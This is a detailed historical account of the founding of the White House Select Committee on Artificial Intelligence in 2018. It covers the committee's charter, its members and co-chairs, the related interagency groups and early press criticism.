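# The Founding of the White House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2018

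## Federal coordination of AI research before May 2018, and the announcement

On May 10, 2018, the White House announced the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a group of senior federal officials whose job was to coordinate the government's own research and development (R&D) on artificial intelligence (AI). Michael Kratsios, who handled technology policy for President Donald Trump, made the announcement at a summit for company executives and academics. The White House had tried to coordinate science across federal agencies for decades, and a lower-ranking group of officials had been doing so for AI since 2016.

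### OSTP and the NSTC

No single department runs American research, and each agency has its own mission and budget. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of university computer science, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk military research, and the National Institutes of Health look for ways to use machine learning to detect cancer. Two White House bodies try to coordinate the agencies' work.

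Congress created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976, three years after President Richard Nixon abolished its predecessor. OSTP advises the president on science and technology, coordinates research programs that involve several agencies, and helps the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, plan federal research spending. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2020), its director has no direct authority over federal agencies or OMB. OSTP and OMB publish a joint memorandum of research priorities and encourage agencies to follow it. The agencies then send their budget proposals to OMB without an OSTP review, and the president, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the final choices. OSTP was also small in this period, with about $5.5 million a year from Congress and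 much of its staff borrowed from other agencies.

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) is the cabinet-level body through which the president coordinates science policy across federal agencies. President Bill Clinton established it in November 1993 through Executive Order 12881. Under the order, the president chairs the council, and its members include the vice president, the heads of departments and agencies with large research programs, and senior White House advisers. All agencies, whether or not they are members, must coordinate their science and technology policy through the NSTC and share information with it about their research budget requests. The order also allows the NSTC to work through committees, task forces and interagency groups, so the White House could create the Select Committee without legislation.

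The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023) reports that the president and cabinet secretaries rarely attend NSTC meetings, although they are members, and that lower-ranking agency officials do the work in committees and subcommittees, most of which OSTP staff chair or co-chair. Congress does not fund the NSTC directly, so participating agencies pay for its activities. They contributed $17.1 million in fiscal year 2018. Some science policy experts have long thought that the NSTC has too little authority over the agencies it coordinates.

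AI involved an unusually large number of these agencies. Garris, in *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, lists sixteen departments, agencies and offices that gave input or approval when federal researchers drafted a national AI research plan in 2016, ranging from NSF and DARPA to the Environmental Protection Agency and the FBI. With that many participants, one agency can easily pay for work that another has already done, or neglect a hard problem because it assumes another agency is working on it. Agencies can also do some things better jointly. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), from the National Science and Technology Council, notes that the government holds large amounts of sensitive data that it cannot simply hand to outside researchers, and suggests secure test environments where academics and companies could work with it.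 The plan also calls for agencies to act together on technical standards and benchmarks, because each one dealt with the research community in its own way.

### The 2016 subcommittee and strategic plan

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) announced the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (the MLAI Subcommittee) on May 3, 2016, in the last year of Barack Obama's presidency. It was part of the Committee on Technology of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC). The NSTC's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists the subcommittee's members as twenty departments and agencies, including the Social Security Administration and the CIA, along with seven offices within the Executive Office of the President. The co-chairs were Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, and Michael Garris, a senior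 scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both were specialists who ranked several levels below the agency heads whom the White House named to the Select Committee two years later.

The MLAI Subcommittee's responsibilities went beyond research. Garris lists seven functions, including coordinating the government's own use of AI, helping agencies with testing, standards, education and privacy, and reporting to federal officials on developments in industry. Another was to publish a strategic plan for unclassified AI research. In June 2016 the subcommittee passed that task to the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research. NITRD formed a task force under Lynne Parker of NSF and Jason Matheny, director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Agency (IARPA), the intelligence community's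 counterpart to DARPA. The government released the resulting National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan (the 2016 strategic plan) in October.

The task force started from an economic argument. Industry would keep investing in AI, but it would underinvest in some important areas because no company could capture the full benefit, and federal money should go there. The 2016 strategic plan then sets out seven strategies:

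- long-term investment in AI research
- methods for people and AI systems to work together
- the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI
- the safety and security of AI systems
- shared public datasets and environments for training and testing
- standards and benchmarks for measuring AI
- a better understanding of the AI research workforce

The plan put unclassified federal spending on AI-related R&D at about $1.1 billion in 2015 and said there was room for more coordination to help that money reach its full potential. According to a footnote, several NITRD working groups dealt with AI in part, but none was responsible for coordinating AI research between agencies. The first of the plan's two recommendations was therefore that agencies develop an "implementation framework" together through NITRD, taking into account each agency's mission, authorities and budget. The plan also called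 for NITRD to consider forming an interagency working group on AI. The second recommendation was a study of the AI research workforce, for which no official data existed. On funding, the plan said only that new programs might be necessary once the framework was in place.

The MLAI Subcommittee continued after the administration that created it left office, though its charter was set to end on July 31, 2017. In slides from 2017, Garris still lists OSTP as one of three co-chairing bodies but names co-chairs only from the Commerce and State departments. By early 2018, the government had a research plan, a working-level group, and its own written finding that coordination was inadequate.

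### Pressure in early 2018

In July 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan aimed to make China the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, according to the translation quoted in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018), and projected an industry worth $150 billion by that year. In the New York Times article *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*, Metz (2018) noted that the plan closely resembled the Obama administration's reports. Elsa Kania, an analyst who helped translate the plan, thought those reports had seemingly prompted it. Experts at American companies and universities told Metz that the Trump White House had done little to follow up on the Obama-era reports.

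The administration's National Security Strategy of December 2017 named AI as a technology critical to growth and security, but C4ISRNET (2018) reported in January that how the administration meant to advance it remained unclear. *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, Metz's article as archived by News Sniffer, quotes Jack Clark, who ran policy work at the AI company OpenAI, as saying that the government might have many small initiatives doing good but "we don't have a central national strategy". He also said that strong government support, including financial support, was missing. Thomas Kalil, a former OSTP official under Obama, objected to the administration's 2018 budget, which by one outside estimate sought to cut research funding across the government by 15 percent. Criticism also came from outside Obama's former staff and the technology industry. In *Trump is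 MIA on AI*, Pethokoukis, a fellow of the pro-market American Enterprise Institute, advised the White House to go back to the 2016 plan and hire a proper science adviser.

Kratsios rejected the charge. He told Metz that AI had been a priority since the administration's first day and that many of his staff were working on it. He also met with an interagency AI committee that the Obama administration had set up. Kratsios thought the agencies should lead on AI policy, with the White House acting as "a convener and a coordinator", while Clark wanted national direction backed by funding. The committee Kratsios announced three months later was much closer to his view of the White House's role than to what Clark had wanted.

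Critics objected in part to Kratsios's own position. He was deputy US chief technology officer and deputy assistant to the president for technology policy, the middle of three ranks of presidential assistant. He was 31, held a bachelor's degree in political science, and had been chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel. More than fifteen months into his term, Trump had not nominated a director of OSTP. Kratsios led the office in practice, and several news outlets described him as its head or acting head. Formally, a career civil servant, Ted Wackler, was performing the director's duties, according to a correction in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Summit Gathering Academia, Business and Government* (2018). The same article put OSTP's staff at around 50, down from 135 under Obama's science adviser, John Holdren.

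The vacancy also affected the NSTC. Clinton's order authorizes the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology to convene and run the council on the president's behalf. Only some OSTP directors have also held that title, but the Congressional Research Service found that no one else has held it while a director was in office. In early 2018 both posts were vacant, and the Senate did not confirm a director, Kelvin Droegemeier, until January 2019.

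### The summit of May 10, 2018

On May 8, the White House announced the White House Summit on Artificial Intelligence for American Industry, which the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) organized and held two days later. OSTP's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018) is the official record. The more than 100 attendees were senior officials, academics, heads of industrial research laboratories, and executives whose companies were adopting AI. Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft sent representatives, and GeekWire reported that the guest list also included Boeing, Mastercard, Ford, United Airlines and the dairy cooperative Land O'Lakes. The organizers deliberately included users of AI as well as its makers. They grouped the industries into food and agriculture, energy and manufacturing, financial services, healthcare, and transportation and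 logistics.

Government attendees included White House staff and senior officials from NSF, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and eight departments: Agriculture, Commerce, Defense, Energy, Health and Human Services, Labor, Transportation, and Treasury. One set of breakout sessions covered issues common to all industries, namely AI research, the workforce, and regulatory barriers to innovation. In the other set, participants split up by industry and described how they were using AI. OSTP's account gives few details of the results. It says attendees "examined new ways" to build research partnerships between government and business, discussed apprenticeships and retraining, and raised the need for the public to understand AI better. It records no commitments from the companies and no disagreements. The White House kept reporters out, so there is no independent account.

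Press reports of Kratsios's speech also relied on the prepared text. Little of that text was about the committee. In three sentences, Kratsios announced a new Select Committee under the NSTC, promised that it would consist of the government's most senior research officials, and said its purpose was to align the agencies' research priorities and better plan and coordinate federal spending on AI. He mentioned it once more, briefly, near the end.

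Kratsios spent far more of the speech on what the government would leave alone. He told the companies that "we will not dictate what is researched and developed" in the private sector, and offered them resources and freedom to explore. He argued that the government often helps innovation most by getting out of the way. He said that officials had not regulated flight before the Wright brothers took off. He favored holding back on AI regulation because the technology was still in its infancy, with most of its benefits and problems unknown. Rules would only push innovation overseas, he said, giving the example of drones, which were delivering medicine in Rwanda in a way that American rules prohibited. He also ruled out international commitments "rooted in fear of worst-case scenarios".

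Kratsios was less relaxed about jobs. He said that some displacement of workers was "inevitable" and that the country could not wait for the market to sort it out. This was a change of tone for the administration. A year earlier, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had dismissed the prospect of AI taking jobs as too distant to be on his radar screen (O'Brien, 2018, *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI*). The remedies Kratsios listed were mostly existing ones: an executive order on apprenticeships, a proposal to open federal student grants to people on short retraining courses, and at least $200 million a year in grants for science and computing education, which private companies had supplemented with $300 million.

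### The administration's case for more coordination

Kratsios also said in the speech that he wanted researchers to have wider access to the national laboratories and to government data, within the limits of privacy and security. This part of the speech connects most directly with the Select Committee. Federal agencies hold a great deal of the data that AI systems could learn from, and no White House office could open it to researchers alone, because the agencies control it.

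The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) wrote in its summary that agencies were spending billions of dollars a year on AI and related technologies, and that "greater return on investment will require greater Federal coordination". The 2016 strategic plan had made much the same argument. The claim is plausible, but OSTP offered little evidence for it. Its explanation of the committee cites no duplicated project, no neglected field and no estimate of what better planning might save.

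In a fact sheet for the summit, the White House stated that federal investment in unclassified R&D for AI and related technologies had grown by over 40 percent since 2015, on top of substantial classified spending. It also described Trump's budget request for fiscal year 2019 as the first to make AI an administration research priority. The fact sheet gives no dollar amounts, and because the growth is measured from more than a year before Trump took office, some of it may have come from Obama's budgets. If the starting point was the $1.1 billion in the 2016 strategic plan, 40 percent growth would bring the total to a little over $1.5 billion, yet the administration had told Metz that spending reached $3 billion in 2017. It conceded that this figure was not directly comparable with the 2015 one, because it was not certain how the previous administration had calculated its total. The totals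 evidently depend on which "related technologies" one includes. The government could not count its AI research consistently, which shows that it had a coordination problem and supports the case for the committee better than the growth figure does.

Some news coverage of the announcement contained errors. Nextgov's *White House Announces Select Committee of Federal AI Experts* and FedScoop's *White House announces creation of Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* both correctly reported that the members would be federal officials, but FedScoop placed the committee inside the NSTC's Committee on Technology, when it was a separate committee at the same level. Two weeks later, *Which Countries Will Win the Global AI Race?* (Radu, 2018), published in U.S. News, incorrectly reported that the government was creating "a committee of academics and private industry experts". Academics and executives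 were guests at the summit, but every seat on the Select Committee went to a federal official.

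## What the charter told the committee to do

The charter is three pages long and has seven lettered clauses, covering designation, purpose and scope, functions, membership, contact with the private sector, termination date, and a closing "determination". The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) printed it in full as an appendix to its summit report. Most of the text describes a body that advises and helps agencies plan their research together, although a few phrases suggest the committee could do more.

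### Designation and purpose

Clause A establishes the Select Committee "by action of" the NSTC, under the 1993 executive order that created the council. The charter's signature lines are for Michael Kratsios, NSF director France Córdova and DARPA director Steven Walker, the three officials who went on to chair the committee, and the council itself did not sign. Of the officials' three posts, only Córdova's is on the order's list of council members.

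According to clause B of the charter, which the National Science and Technology Council issued, the committee's purpose is to "advise and assist the NSTC" in making federal AI research more effective and productive. The committee was also to address policy matters that cut across agencies, and to serve as "a formal mechanism for interagency policy coordination" and for developing federal AI activities. The clause names seven technical areas:

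- autonomous systems, such as drones and self-driving cars
- biometric identification, which means recognizing people by their faces, fingerprints or other physical traits
- computer vision, the analysis of images and video
- human-computer interactions
- machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data
- natural language processing, which deals with human speech and writing
- robotics

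The word "including" comes before the list, so the committee could take up other areas. The seven areas overlap a good deal. Biometric identification, for example, is one use of machine learning. The clause does not rank the areas or assign any to an agency.

Clause B ends with a second list, which describes the work involved in better coordination. The committee would advise the Executive Office of the President on research priorities, create "balanced and comprehensive" research programs, establish structures for planning, make better use of federal data and computing, and support a technical AI workforce. Clause C then sets out five "principal functions", which do not quite match that list. None of them covers training AI workers, for example, although Clause B makes supporting the workforce part of the committee's purpose.

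### Advising, coordinating and directing

The charter mixes together three kinds of power. Advising means giving an opinion to someone else, who then decides. Coordinating means getting agencies to compare their plans and divide up the work, with each agency still free to refuse. Directing means giving an order that an agency must follow, or controlling the money it needs. Sorted this way, the five functions in clause C look like this:

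| Function | Kind of power |
|---|---|
| (i) Facilitate planning, coordination and communication on AI research among agencies | Coordinating |
| (ii) Identify and define interagency priorities, advise the NSTC on them, and recommend options for the administration's research priorities | Advising |
| (iii) Encourage agency AI programs, including partnerships with universities and companies, that help competitiveness, growth and jobs | Advising |
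| (iv) Identify ways to improve federal datasets and to give outside researchers more access to federal data and computing | Advising |
| (v) Coordinate with other NSTC committees and help documents from its own working groups through NSTC clearance | Coordinating |

None of the five functions lets the committee direct an agency. The best evidence to the contrary is the phrase in clause B about "creating" research programs, which on its own suggests that the committee would decide which programs should exist. But the phrase comes in a passage about improving coordination, and the matching function in clause C is only to "encourage" programs that belong to the agencies.

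Clause C also ends with a general instruction to take "such actions as may be necessary or appropriate" to carry out the five functions. This instruction is narrow, because it applies only to those functions, and clause C opens by limiting them to what the 1993 order and existing law permit. That order, the White House's *Establishment of the National Science and Technology Council* (1993), uses almost the same words to describe what the president's science assistant may do to run the council. The determination in clause G also fits the narrow reading, since it justifies the committee on the ground that the executive branch can best perform its duties through "the advice and counsel of such a group".

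The phrase about establishing structures was more literal, because the committee could set up groups beneath it and give them work. NITRD records that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Select Committee approved a new AI working group on June 27, 2018. At its second meeting, that November, the committee gave "tasking guidance" to the working group and to the older MLAI Subcommittee, according to OSTP's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018). The committee was directing work to some extent, but the groups it directed were interagency bodies with no research budgets of their own.

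The committee could also draw on the standing of the NSTC. The 1993 order requires agencies to cooperate with the council and give it the information and assistance it requests, as far as the law permits. The council also makes recommendations to the OMB director on research budgets. An agency would therefore have found it hard to refuse to describe its AI research to a committee acting for the council, though it did not have to change that research on the committee's advice. Members could also act through their own jobs. If Walker agreed in a meeting that DARPA should fund something, he could start the work on his authority as DARPA's director.

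### Four test cases

The charter gave the committee no money and no power to award grants. The Congressional Research Service explains that agencies pay for research under NSTC initiatives from their own research budgets. If the members had agreed that the country needed a new AI laboratory, NSF or the Department of Energy would have had to pay for it with money from Congress.

The committee could have tried to influence the budget request. Early in each cycle, OSTP asks agencies to recommend research priorities, and interagency groups divide the work in fields that several agencies share. OSTP later works with OMB to review the agencies' proposals. A recommendation from the Select Committee could matter at either stage, but the president still made the final decision on the request, which was only a proposal to Congress.

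Function (iv), the most loosely written of the five, covers datasets. Under it, the committee is to "identify opportunities to improve the quality of Federal datasets" and "increase access to Federal data and computational resources" for researchers outside government. This could mean that the committee should identify opportunities to do both, or that it should increase access itself. The first reading is supported by OSTP's summit report, where the task is only to "identify opportunities". On either reading, the committee could not make an agency release anything. The function applies only "as appropriate and as permitted by law", and the charter contains no procedure for overruling an agency that refuses. The agency that held the data decided whether to release it, within the limits of laws such as the Privacy Act of 1974. The president could have ordered agencies to be more open, and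 Congress could have required it by statute.

The committee had no power to regulate commercial products. The charter gave it functions concerning research, data and agency programs, but none concerning rules for companies. Members could have discussed regulation as one of the "national and international policy matters" in clause B, but a discussion would not have bound any company. The power to regulate belonged to agencies that Congress had authorized to do so. OSTP's summit report gives examples. The Food and Drug Administration had approved an AI-based device for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, the month before the summit. The Department of Transportation had issued nonbinding guidance to developers of automated vehicles, and Federal Aviation Administration rules restricted drone flights.

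The committee could do the most on national security, because function (ii) expressly included "priority areas of AI R&D critical to national security". Members could therefore name such areas and send the list to the NSTC. They could not make the list official policy, since the same function only allowed them to "recommend options" for the administration's research priorities.

OMB and OSTP issued the official priorities in a memorandum on July 31, 2018, about five weeks after the committee approved the AI working group. In the memorandum, *FY 2020 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, Mulvaney and Kratsios (2018) called for "prioritized investment" in AI, hypersonics, a modernized nuclear deterrent and several other technologies to help maintain military superiority. They also told agencies to invest in fundamental and applied AI research. Ambrose (2018), in *Trump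 Administration Identifies R&D Priorities for Its Next Budget Request*, noted that the previous year's memorandum had mentioned machine learning only in passing, while the new one had a section on AI, quantum information science and advanced computing.

Mick Mulvaney, the director of OMB, and Kratsios, who signed for OSTP, do not mention the Select Committee in their memorandum, though its members may have had some influence on this change. They tell agencies to use the NSTC to coordinate and plan their research, as the previous year's memorandum had also done. Kratsios was also a co-chair of the committee, which makes its influence harder to judge. As co-chair he could recommend priorities, and at OSTP he could issue them jointly with Mulvaney. Even the memorandum was guidance for budget requests and provided no money.

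### Subjects missing from the charter

The charter's stated goals are continued American leadership, national security, competitiveness, economic growth and job creation. It does not contain the words safety, ethics, fairness, privacy, transparency or accountability, and it mentions standards only in the title of a Commerce Department official.

The 2016 strategic plan was broader, with strategies on ethics and safety, and the charter did not cancel it. *National Science Foundation Seeks Comments on Artificial Intelligence* (Hall, Brennan and colleagues, 2018), a note by lawyers at Hogan Lovells, describes the summit and the charter as building on the Obama administration's work. The committee spent part of its November meeting on how to update the plan.

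The charter allowed the committee to discuss safety and privacy but did not require it to. A shared research program on AI safety would fit within function (ii), and the phrase "as permitted by law" in function (iv) brings in the privacy laws that already covered federal data. The recent activities that officials presented in November included a collaboration between NSF and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, on social problems arising from the technology. The reason the drafters left out the words is not clear from the text.

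### The shorter list in the summit report

OSTP's summit report condenses the committee's work into four tasks. The committee would advise the White House on interagency research priorities, consider creating federal partnerships with industry and academia, establish structures to improve planning, and identify opportunities to use federal data and computing to support AI research.

The short list describes the committee's powers fairly well, in places better than clause B. It drops "creating" research programs and has the committee only "consider" partnerships. It also omits national security, the AI workforce, the quality of federal datasets and the seven technical areas. The summit report adds that the Select Committee would give "guidance and direction" to the existing MLAI Subcommittee. The charter does not include this role or mention the subcommittee by name.

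Press accounts differed on how much power the committee had. FedScoop kept close to the charter's verbs and said the committee would help define goals, coordinate plans and encourage agency initiatives. Defense One's *Here’s What the White House’s AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018) described the group as "charged with establishing partnerships" between government, companies and independent researchers, a stronger role than either the charter or the summit report gives it.

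### The start and end dates

Official sources give different dates for the committee's creation. OSTP's summit report, dated May 10, 2018, states that the White House chartered it "today", while a later White House page gives June 2018. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that requested government records on the committee, cited the charter with a date of May 9. In a second request that June, EPIC (2018) wrote that the NSTC had established the committee on May 9 and that the White House had announced it the next day.

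June is wrong as a founding date because the charter existed by May 10, when FedScoop's report on that day's summit described the membership "according to the charter." The later White House page probably confused the committee's creation with its first meeting, which took place in June. The charter most likely took effect on May 9 and became public at the summit the next day, though it has a separate date line for each of the three signatures, and the signers may not all have signed on the same day. Kratsios told the members at their first meeting that his office had proposed the committee earlier in the year.

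Clause F terminated the charter on December 31, 2020, about three weeks before the end of Trump's term, which gave the committee a little over two and a half years. The charter set no number of meetings, required no public report before that date, and had no procedure for renewal. However, reaching an end date did not always end an NSTC group. The MLAI Subcommittee had a 2017 end date but still existed in May 2018, when the Select Committee was to guide it. In January 2021, days after the Select Committee's charter expired, the White House announced that the committee would become permanent under a new law.

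## The members and the three co-chairs

Clause D of the National Science and Technology Council's charter lists ten seats. Six belonged to officials who ran or oversaw research at federal agencies, and four to offices within the Executive Office of the President.

| Seat | Holder in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Undersecretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology | Walter Copan |
| Undersecretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | Michael Griffin |
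| Director of DARPA (co-chair) | Steven Walker |
| Undersecretary of Energy for Science | Paul Dabbar |
| Director of NSF (co-chair) | France Córdova |
| Director of IARPA | Jason Matheny |
| National Security Council | Unnamed representative |
| Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, part of OMB | Unnamed representative |
| OMB | Unnamed representative |
| OSTP (co-chair) | Michael Kratsios |

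Defense One named these seven people when it reported on the committee's first meeting. Some earlier coverage named Peter Highnam for DARPA instead. Nextgov listed him as the agency's director in May, but he was its deputy director, as AIwire's *U.S. Forms AI Brain Trust* stated. The charter gave the seat to the director, and Steven Walker had testified to a House subcommittee in that role two months before the summit (*Statement by Dr. Steven Walker*, 2018).

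Descriptions of the members' rank also varied. Kratsios called them the government's most senior research officials, which is fair. Nextgov called them the leading AI researchers in government, although they served on the committee as research managers. The National Science and Technology Council's 2019 update to the strategic plan describes the committee as "the heads of departments and agencies" with the main responsibility for AI research. But none of the six agency officials headed a cabinet department. Córdova, Walker and Matheny headed agencies, and the other three were undersecretaries, though Copan also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

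### What each agency brought

AIwire reported that NSF spent more than $100 million a year on AI research at universities, while a slide that NSF (2021) later released gives a total of nearly $450 million for fiscal year 2018. The two figures are compatible because NSF classed over $100 million of the larger sum as "core" AI research. The rest covered applications, computer systems and infrastructure.

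Some of DARPA's past projects, such as the internet and voice recognition, had become civilian technologies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018), Trump requested $3.44 billion for DARPA in fiscal year 2019, an increase of 12 percent. The request covered all of DARPA's fields, but Walker had told senators in 2017 that AI, autonomous systems and human-machine interfaces were becoming relevant to many of the agency's programs. One program sought machine-learning systems that would keep improving with experience. In September 2018 DARPA announced a larger campaign, AI Next, whose goals included more reliable and secure AI, systems that need less data and power, and commonsense reasoning.

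IARPA funded high-risk research for the intelligence agencies, and Matheny already knew the coordination problem well from his work on the 2016 strategic plan.

The Department of Energy had recently launched the Summit supercomputer, and by November Summit and Sierra, another of its machines, were the two fastest in the world. The Commerce Department contributed mostly through NIST, which develops technical standards and tests. In his 2017 slides, Garris lists the qualities that such tests should help establish in AI systems, including safety, reliability, privacy and freedom from harmful bias. With Copan, the committee therefore had a member whose agency worked on subjects missing from the charter.

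Griffin oversaw research and engineering across the Defense Department, the largest funder of federal R&D. He and the representatives of DARPA, IARPA and the National Security Council gave defense, intelligence and security bodies four of the ten seats.

OMB had two seats, one through the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, which oversees the government's information technology. Budget officials could therefore hear the case for a joint program before the agencies' requests reached them.

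### Why three co-chairs

OSTP, NSF and DARPA co-chaired the committee. The charter does not rank the three, provide a rule for settling disagreements between them, or explain why they were chosen, though they had different strengths.

OSTP had access to the president's staff but almost no research money. NSF and DARPA had money and close ties to researchers, but spent the money differently. As the Congressional Research Service explains, a DARPA program manager can create a program, choose projects without peer review, and end them quickly if they fail. DARPA usually supports a project for three to five years. NSF program managers generally inherit existing programs, must use review panels of other researchers, and choose projects mainly by the panels' rankings. DARPA could therefore move faster than NSF on an unusual idea.

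The three co-chairs brought together White House access, civilian science and defense research, which suited a committee meant to coordinate research spending. But neither of the agencies sharing the chair with OSTP wrote technical standards or regulated AI products, and the departments that would mostly use AI, in hospitals or on roads, had no co-chair.

The two funding agencies, DARPA and NSF, already did some joint work. The committee discussed a new research partnership between them at its first meeting, and the 2019 strategic plan describes a joint funding program for energy-efficient hardware that could run machine learning in real time, although two agencies could arrange such a program without a select committee.

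### Walker and Griffin

The Pentagon had two members on the committee, Walker and Griffin. Walker was a co-chair and Griffin an ordinary member, but Griffin was the more senior official at the Defense Department, and Walker reported to him for most or all of the committee's existence.

Griffin's post, undersecretary for research and engineering, was new. Congress had abolished the position of undersecretary for acquisition, technology and logistics and divided its work between two undersecretaries, effective February 1, 2018. The Senate confirmed Griffin two weeks later. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) describes the holder of the post as the department's chief technology officer and fourth-highest official.

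Under the old structure, DARPA's director reported to the acquisition undersecretary through an assistant secretary for research and engineering. A Department of Defense memorandum of January 31, 2018 moved the assistant secretary's staff and resources to the new research and engineering office, effective the next day. Walker therefore probably reported to Griffin by the time of the summit, but the change was still under way. Under the department's plan, the new undersecretary would decide the final arrangement for DARPA, and officials reportedly expected the whole reorganization to take two years.

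On July 13, 2018, the deputy secretary of defense signed a memorandum under which DARPA reported to Griffin through a new deputy undersecretary. The Congressional Research Service's DARPA report of July 24 still described the old reporting line. Griffin spoke of Walker as part of his senior team in an August 2019 talk that appears in the Hudson Institute's *Ensuring U.S. Technological Superiority*.

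In the same talk, Griffin recalled that about fifteen months earlier his office had still been working on its charter. That may be one reason the White House chose DARPA, founded in 1958, as a co-chair, though the record contains no explanation.

The reversal of rank probably mattered little in meetings, because the co-chairs could not give other members orders. But Griffin's authority over Walker did limit DARPA's independence. If they disagreed about what the Defense Department should do, Griffin could settle the matter at the Pentagon, even though Walker co-chaired the committee. Córdova had no superior among the members.

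### Departments without a listed seat

Five of the eight departments that sent senior officials to the summit had no listed seat on the committee: Agriculture, Health and Human Services, Labor, Transportation, and Treasury. Health and Human Services was perhaps the most surprising omission, since it includes the National Institutes of Health, whose AI work Kratsios had praised at the summit. He had also spoken there about lost jobs, but Labor had no seat.

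The charter let the co-chairs designate other departments, agencies and White House offices to be represented "as necessary." They did not need the president's approval or a new charter to do so. They could add only parts of the federal government, so they could not give a seat to a university or a company.

The list had apparently not changed by June 5, when Jim Kurose, assistant director for AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), presented the same ten seats to an advisory committee at NIST in *A perspective on Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Later that year, OSTP listed new Transportation Department guidance on automated vehicles among the activities officials presented to the Select Committee. This suggests that the department had some contact with the Select Committee, but OSTP did not say whether the co-chairs had formally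 added it as a member.

Most of the departments omitted from the Select Committee had belonged to the lower-level MLAI Subcommittee. Garris's 2017 membership list for the subcommittee includes Health and Human Services, Labor, Transportation, and Treasury, as well as departments such as Education and Veterans Affairs. Agriculture is missing from that list too. The White House reorganized the subcommittee in 2018, so the list is only a guide to who took part afterward.

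### Deputies and the first meeting

Undersecretaries and agency directors had little time to compare research programs in detail. In a May 2018 email, Kratsios asked the members to name deputies and told them that the summit had been "well received by industry and academia". The email became public when EPIC (2018) obtained it from NSF through a freedom of information request. According to Defense One, the MLAI Subcommittee that took on the committee's work that summer consisted of deputies and assistant directors.

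The committee held its first meeting on June 27, 2018. EPIC placed the meeting in May, but OSTP's own account gives June. The exact date is that of the AI working group's approval, which Defense One reported as part of the meeting. Members discussed the Summit supercomputer and the Defense Department's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was to supply the department with AI tools. They also worked on policies to prioritize AI research, make better use of federal data and computing, and train researchers.

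Jackson's article in the trade publication ExecutiveGov, *AI Select Committee Discusses Regulatory Efforts on R&D At Inaugural Meeting*, described these discussions as being about "regulatory efforts." The policies she listed, such as support for AI researchers and cooperation with other AI groups, were research policies and did not involve rules for companies.

### The subcommittee and the working group

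At the summit, OSTP had said that the MLAI Subcommittee would continue as a "community of practice" where federal AI researchers could exchange knowledge. After the June meeting, it had a more demanding role as the Select Committee's implementation arm. Its leaders were Kurose, Erwin Gianchandani of NSF, Chuck Romine of NIST and J. Stephen Binkley of the Department of Energy. The 2019 strategic plan lists its duties as carrying out tasks from the Select Committee, maintaining the strategic plan, and dealing with policy issues in areas such as testing, standards and education.

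The AI working group was new. NITRD described the group's approval as one of the Select Committee's first actions and as fulfilling a recommendation in the 2016 strategic plan. OSTP and the leaders of the NITRD Subcommittee, which oversees the program, chose two co-chairs: Henry Kautz, who ran the NSF division responsible for research on intelligent systems, and Jeff Alstott, a program manager at IARPA. The other members were research managers and technical experts from across the government.

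The working group reported to both the MLAI Subcommittee, which connected it to the Select Committee, and the NITRD Subcommittee, which produces an annual supplement to the president's budget. The working group was responsible for reporting government-wide spending on AI research in that supplement. A regular report could at least establish one method of counting, although each agency would still have to decide which of its projects were AI research.

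The working group was the only new body. Defense One incorrectly reported that the members had "established two subcommittees" at the meeting, the MLAI Subcommittee and the NITRD Subcommittee, and that officials were still working out who would lead the second. The MLAI Subcommittee dated from 2016, and the NITRD Subcommittee already had co-chairs, who helped choose the working group's leaders. The mistake is understandable, since NITRD itself described the MLAI Subcommittee as "recently reconstituted".

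The Select Committee began updating the strategic plan in September 2018. The working group had to write the draft and propose how to track whether agencies carried out the plan.

NSF was the only agency with a leader at all three levels, through Córdova, Gianchandani and Kautz. It may have had more influence than those posts alone gave it, because its slide on "NSF leadership in AI" also lists OSTP's assistant directors for AI among the agency's contributions. DARPA co-chaired the Select Committee but led neither of the groups that did the detailed work.

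## Objections to a closed committee of officials, and what followed

Critics objected to the Select Committee almost as soon as Kratsios announced it. Some thought coordinating existing research was no substitute for a funded national strategy. Others objected that officials would shape AI policy in private.

### Coordination without a strategy or money

Critics of the committee's lack of funding compared the United States with other countries. On the day of the summit, Quartz reported that many governments had committed millions in new public funding to AI, while the White House had announced none. Kratsios had also told companies that the government would not plan how AI should develop. A committee that helps agencies organize the research they already fund cannot supply new money or set goals for the country. The critics concluded that the United States still lacked what its competitors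 had. Quartz's headline was that the White House's plan was not to have a plan, and Wired's headline the next day was that the administration was playing "catch-up".

Defense Secretary James Mattis made a related case. In May, shortly after the committee was announced, he wrote to Trump to urge a "whole of country" strategy for AI, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, which drew on a New York Times report. He suggested a presidential commission that could inspire a national effort well beyond defense. The published extracts of his letter contain no criticism of the Select Committee, and Mattis may have thought it useful but too small. The letter still matters more than the press criticism, because two of the committee's ten members worked for him.

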